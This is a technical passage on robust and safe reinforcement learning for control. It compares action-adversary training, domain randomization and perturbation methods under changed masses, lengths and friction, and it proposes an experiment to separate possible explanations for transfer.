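| Frictionless cart, 25 percent heavier | Yes | Yes, if α ≥ 0.1 |
| Frictionless cart, 20 percent lighter | Yes | Not at large commands |
| Single-joint link, 10 percent longer | Yes | Yes, if α ≥ 0.124 |
| Pole on a cart, 25 percent longer | No | No |
| Floor too slippery for the feet to grip | No | No |

Overrides cannot represent any of these changes, for the same reason that they cannot represent a lasting motor fault. So if PR-MDP training works with changed masses or lengths, that is an experimental finding and does not follow from the guarantee.

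Even for a matched change, the reward and cost need checking. The imitation moves like the heavier cart but exerts less force, as with the weakened motor and the heavier weight in the previous section. It may therefore stay within a force limit that the heavier cart exceeds, in which case the worst-case cost from training may be too low for that cart. Costs that depend only on position and speed don't have this problem.

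### Input perturbations and stability margins

Control engineers have long studied uncertainty by placing a perturbation between the controller and the machine. The gain margin is the largest constant factor by which the perturbation can multiply every command without making the system unstable. The delay margin is the longest extra delay the system can tolerate.

Suppose a controller brakes the frictionless cart with a force of K times its speed and updates the force every T seconds. Between updates, the speed is multiplied by

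1 − K T / M

The cart comes to rest only if KT/M is between 0 and 2. If KT/M is 1.6, the gain margin is 2/1.6 = 1.25. Adding 25 percent to the mass lowers KT/M to 1.28, and the cart settles faster. Removing 20 percent of the original mass raises KT/M to 2, and the cart's velocity changes sign at every update without shrinking. A lighter cart can therefore fail to stop when a heavier one would, even though its motor has more force to spare.

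Preparing a controller for a heavy cart can reduce the loss of mass it tolerates. A controller with KT/M = 1.28 tolerates a 36 percent loss. If training against weak actuators raises this ratio to 1.6, the controller will brake a heavier cart as well as it used to brake the normal one, but tolerate only a 20 percent loss. Tests should therefore include lighter bodies as well as heavier ones.

An engineer can measure the gain margin of a neural network policy by multiplying its commands by factors above and below 1 until the machine becomes unstable. This test takes little effort because the machine itself stays the same. The engineer learns little from it about how the policy would handle a longer pole, which changes how the pole responds to the cart as well as how the cart responds to the motor.

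### Early tests with changed mass and friction

Tessler and colleagues' PR-MDP policies outperformed ordinary DDPG on Hopper robots with changed mass. No PR-MDP includes a lasting change of mass, so the guarantee can't explain the gain. Tessler and colleagues also used these tests to choose the training settings, so the scores probably overstate how well the method would handle changes in a parameter not used for tuning.

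A contrary result appeared in the same year. Abdullah, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, tested PR-MDP training on simulated robots with changed dynamics and found it "lacking in robustness". Their own method, WR²L, lets the adversary choose physical parameters of the simulator, such as the density of the torso or the friction of the ground:

max over π of ( min over φ of J_r(π, φ) ), with average distance from the original model ≤ ε

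Here φ is the list of parameters. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution of next states into another. A fixed ε allows frequent small errors or rare large ones, but not frequent large ones. To find harmful parameters, the method adds random changes to φ, runs the simulator and estimates from the returns which direction of change lowers them most.

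WR²L had an advantage in this comparison because it trained on the kind of change used in the tests. The 2019 action-robust method may also have been limited by DDPG, the algorithm it is built on. Abdullah and colleagues left ordinary DDPG out of their main results because it showed no significant robustness even on an inverted pendulum. The result is a reason not to assume that PR-MDP training carries over to changed physical parameters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the overrides.

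*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* tested blending on three simulated robots with changed mass. Policies trained at α = 0.2 usually kept a larger share of their original return than policies trained without an adversary, while α = 0.01 had less effect. For a frictionless cart, α = 0.2 covers mass increases of up to 67 percent, and α = 0.01 only 2 percent. These figures don't apply to a legged robot's torso, but the two values of α differ so much that the weaker effect at 0.01 is unsurprising.

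Measuring the share of return that a policy keeps can be misleading. A policy that drops from 2,000 to 1,800 keeps 90 percent, while one that drops from 3,000 to 2,400 keeps only 80 percent but still has the higher return on the changed robot. This problem is relevant here because strong blending lowered the original return on two of the three robots. The paper also reports that its adaptive method, A2P, outperformed the ordinary algorithm when mass and friction changed.

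### Safety limits in changed bodies

The most informative experiments on constrained policies come from Queeney and Benosman and from *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, which uses the same design and adds further methods. Both train policies on five simulated tasks, each with 1,000 steps and a limit of 100 unsafe steps, then change one physical parameter and check whether the policy still stays within the limit.

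| Task | A step is costly when | Changed parameter | Training value | Test range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | The cart leaves its permitted range | Pole length | 1.00 | 0.75 to 1.25 |
| Two-legged walking and running | A joint moves too fast | Torso length | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Four-legged walking and running | A joint angle leaves its permitted range | Torso density | 1,000 | 500 to 1,500 |

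All three changes are unmatched, at least for part of the motion, so they are a demanding test of an action adversary. The PR-MDP adversary maximized cost and was updated once for every ten policy updates. Training lasted a million steps, with five random seeds per method. Each policy then ran ten times in each changed environment, without the adversary.

Every method used CRPO as its underlying algorithm, which alternates between improving reward and lowering cost. The table gives the share of test cases in which a policy met the budget. Reward and cost are averages relative to ordinary safe training.

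| Training method | Within budget | Relative reward | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PR-MDP, ρ = 0.05 | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| PR-MDP, ρ = 0.10 | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Domain randomization, tested parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization, other parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| RAMU, equal weights | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| RAMU, more weight on bad outcomes | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
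| OTP | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |

Overrides on one step in twenty raised the share of cases within budget from 51 to 82 percent and slightly increased the reward. Doubling their frequency raised that share by another six percentage points but reduced the reward below that of ordinary training. Even the safest method exceeded the budget in 12 percent of cases. A test range closer to the training value would raise the share within budget for every method.

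Domain randomization used the middle half of the test range for training. It earned the most reward but was less safe than either PR-MDP version, probably because it optimizes the average over bodies. On two-legged and four-legged running, it did not reliably meet the budget outside its training range.

In the cart-pole version of this test, varying the pole's mass during training did not prepare the policy for changes in the pole's length. The policy broke the limit in more cases than one trained with fixed physical parameters.

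*RAMU.* Risk-averse model uncertainty (RAMU), the method that Queeney and Benosman propose, needs no adversary. For each recorded step from state s to s′, it creates five altered next states of the form

s + (s′ − s)(1 + x)

where x is a random number between −0.2 and 0.2, drawn separately for each coordinate of the state. RAMU computes the critic's target for each of the five, sorts the targets from worst to best and takes a weighted average. With the risk setting in the experiments, the weights are about 0.46, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06. It sorts separately for reward and cost, so each critic gives most weight to the outcome that is worst for its own quantity.

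Optimal transport perturbations (OTP) use the same formula, but two small neural networks choose x, one to lower the reward and the other to raise the cost. The average change is 2 percent per coordinate. The altered states appear only in the critics' targets, so neither OTP nor RAMU disturbs the machine during data collection.

OTP's guarantee covers every model in its uncertainty set, but the tested bodies lie well outside that set. The implementation limits each coordinate's change to 4 percent, whereas making the pole 25 percent longer can reduce its angular acceleration by 20 percent. OTP's high safety score is therefore an experimental finding, just as the PR-MDP's is.

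Altering each coordinate separately can also produce impossible motion, such as an angle that changes without a matching angular velocity. Abdullah and colleagues found such motion when they let an adversary alter a neural network model of the dynamics, so they perturbed simulator parameters instead. This problem evidently didn't prevent RAMU or OTP from improving safety in these tasks.

OTP and the PR-MDP with ρ = 0.10 have almost the same totals, and the difference in safety is not statistically significant. But the PR-MDP policies met the budget reliably on the two four-legged tasks, while OTP did better on the cart-pole and both two-legged tasks. The four-legged tasks changed the density of the robot's torso, which has much the same effect as changing motor strength while the feet are firmly on the ground. This might explain the pattern, but the robots, cost limits and parameters all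 differed, so the experiments can't confirm it.

OTP had the lowest total cost during training, whereas PR-MDP had the highest on the four-legged tasks.

The choice of underlying algorithm also affected safety. With a Lagrange multiplier in place of CRPO, ordinary safe training met the budget in 62 percent of test cases, up from 51, and OTP met it in 92 percent, up from 87. During training in the unchanged environment, however, the ordinary policy stayed within budget only 85 percent of the time with the multiplier, compared with 97 percent under CRPO. Comparing robust and ordinary methods that use different algorithms could therefore misrepresent the benefit of robustness.

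### What a wider comparison found in 2026

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, compared 17 robust algorithms with six ordinary ones under 273 disturbed conditions. The robust algorithms target changes in dynamics, observations or the meaning of a scene, but not in actions, so the comparison includes neither PR-MDP nor NR-MDP training. The comparison is still useful here because it measures how often a method helps against a disturbance it was not designed for.

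The main comparison tested robust and ordinary methods on simulated robots and vehicles under changes to gravity, body shape, motor strength and similar quantities. On the scoring scale, a poor reference policy gets about 0 and a good one about 100. On average, the robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than the ordinary ones under the mildest changes and 5.1 points higher under the most severe. Both groups performed worse as the changes grew.

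Methods that vary the training environment, such as domain randomization, gained 6.6 points over the algorithms they build on. Online methods that leave the physics unchanged and address observations or misleading correlations gained 5.5 points. The uncertainty intervals overlap almost completely, so the methods designed for changed dynamics had little measurable advantage as a group. However, two of the three methods in the second group trained for about 5 million steps, while the ordinary algorithm they build on trained for 2 million.

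Chen and colleagues also tested one type of disturbance at a time on Hopper. Among the online methods, domain randomization with the standard algorithm SAC did best under changed dynamics and delayed execution. ATLA-SA, which trains against an adversary that disturbs observations, did best when either observations or actions were disturbed. They conclude that the disturbance a method was designed for does not reliably predict where it does best.

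The action tests behind these rankings added random noise of about 10 percent, shifted every command by 5 percent, or pushed against the chosen action by 10 or 20 percent. The dynamics tests were three changes in motor strength, a recurring push of 60 newtons and random noise in the state. None of them changed mass, length or friction. The three changes in motor strength are actuator faults in the terms used here, and blending with α = 0.1 would cover the one that lowers strength to 80 percent for a whole run. A high rank on dynamics is therefore weak evidence that a policy can handle a changed body.

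ATLA-SA's lead under disturbed actions has several possible causes. Its policy has a memory of the last 100 steps, so it could detect a constant shift in its commands and correct for it. Its training also included an extra term that discourages large changes in action when the observation changes slightly, and lasted longer than that of most of the other methods. The result shows that training without an action adversary can produce robustness to disturbed actions, but it doesn't show which of these differences was responsible.

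Combined changes were much harder for policies to handle. One test on Hopper varied friction, mass and motor strength together and added pushes, torque noise and a delay of one or two steps. The strongest online method and the strongest offline method, which learns from a fixed set of recorded data, both fell below half their normal scores. Each change did less damage on its own, so testing mass, friction and delay separately can make a policy look safer than it is.

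A test with a robot arm opening a drawer shows why the engineer should measure cost separately from success. The test compared ordinary domain randomization with SPiDR, a robust safe method that trains with a cost limit and penalizes actions whose outcomes vary widely across simulators. Under changes in friction, mass, damping and delay beyond the training range, each method opened the drawer in 99.6 percent of runs. SPiDR kept the joint-limit cost within budget in 84 percent of episodes, while domain randomization never did.

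### Why a policy might transfer without a guarantee

PR-MDP training improved safety under changes that its guarantee does not cover. At least three explanations are possible, and each would be a reason to use a different training method, often one that needs less computation.

*Regularization.* Training on disturbed outcomes may stop the policy from relying on precise details of the simulator. Tessler and colleagues suggest that action robustness acts as implicit regularization, meaning a restriction that makes a learned solution less sensitive to its training data. The strongest evidence is RAMU with equal weights, which averages over random changes with no adversary and no extra weight on bad outcomes. It raised the share of cases within budget from 51 to 74 percent. Adding the extra weight raised it by only six more points.

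An adversary's actions also make the machine explore, and the policy may learn to recover from the states it reaches. This would fit the earlier finding that PR-MDP training needed those actions in its data. But OTP met the budget in 87 percent of cases without disturbing the data, so this level of safety does not require extra exploration, although overrides may achieve it that way.

Training with the adversary may make the controller more cautious in general. If each of the roughly 50 overrides per run at ρ = 0.05 causes one costly step, the overrides use half the budget. Without the adversary at test time, those 50 steps become a safety margin against the effects of any changed parameter. At ρ = 0.10, the overrides alone would use the entire budget, so the controller would have to be even more cautious. The results fit this explanation, since doubling ρ made the policies safer but reduced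 their reward.

If caution is the main cause, an engineer could get the same benefit by training an ordinary policy with a budget of 50. The published experiments don't include this comparison, so they can't show whether training against an adversary helps more than lowering the budget.

### A test that separates the explanations

The cart and pole suit this test because changing the cart's mass is matched, while changing the pole's length is not. The engineer trains six policies with the same algorithm, network, memory and number of updates, varying only the budget and where the disturbance enters.

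| Training run | Actions during data collection | Critics' targets | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The policy's own | Ordinary | B |
| Cautious | The policy's own | Ordinary | Below B |
| Random overrides | Random on some steps | Average over random overrides | B |
| Exploration only | Adversary's on some steps | Ordinary | B |
| Targets only | The policy's own | Worst case | B |
| Full method | Adversary's on some steps | Worst case | B |

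The engineer should set the cautious policy's budget so that this policy and the full method's policy have equal cost on the unchanged machine. Otherwise the effect of robustness would again be mixed with that of a larger margin. The exploration-only run needs an algorithm, such as DDPG, that can learn from actions chosen by another policy. This run can take its adversary from the full method.

Each policy then faces heavier and lighter carts, longer and shorter poles, and combinations of the two. Equal percentages aren't equally severe, so the engineer first finds changes in mass and length that raise the ordinary policy's cost by the same amount. The results can then distinguish the explanations:

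- If the cautious policy does as well as the full method, the adversary adds nothing beyond a lower budget.
- If random overrides do as well, hostile ones are unnecessary.
- If the exploration-only policy does as well, the benefit comes from the variety of the data.
- If the targets-only policy does as well, the engineer can get the benefit without disturbing the machine during training.

Testing whether the guarantee itself matters requires blending, because overrides do not cover a changed mass. For a frictionless cart, an NR-MDP covers a mass of up to

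1 / (1 − 2α)

times the original, which is 1.11 for α = 0.05, 1.25 for α = 0.1 and 1.67 for α = 0.2. A light pole changes these values only slightly. If coverage explains the transfer, a larger α should extend the range of heavier carts that the policy can handle and do much less for longer poles. If both ranges grow together, regularization or caution is the more likely cause.

The engineer can also check the simulator by reducing the motor's effectiveness to 0.8 on the original cart. Without the pole or friction, the result should exactly match that of a 25 percent heavier cart. A large difference suggests friction or an error in how the simulator limits force.

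The engineer should not use the final test's physical parameters to choose ρ, α or any other setting. The number of test environments is also a poor measure of independent evidence, because the same few policies are tested in all of them. Five seeds give five independent training runs, whether the engineer tests each policy in ten environments or a thousand.

Ten runs per environment are enough to estimate an average cost but not to rule out rare failures. If a policy stays within its limit in all ten, the chance of a violation on a given run could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the chance is below 1 percent at the same confidence takes 299 runs without a violation. Results for each policy should include the undiscounted cost in the worst environment and in the worst single run, as well as both the reward itself and the share of it that the policy kept.

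If the policy fails with a longer pole, increasing ρ or α may make it more cautious, but the adversary still won't be able to change the pole's length. The engineer should measure how much the length can vary and include that range in training, by drawing lengths at random or letting the adversary choose them. Random lengths are simpler to implement, but the experiments with domain randomization suggest that an adversary is better when the cost limit must hold for every length.
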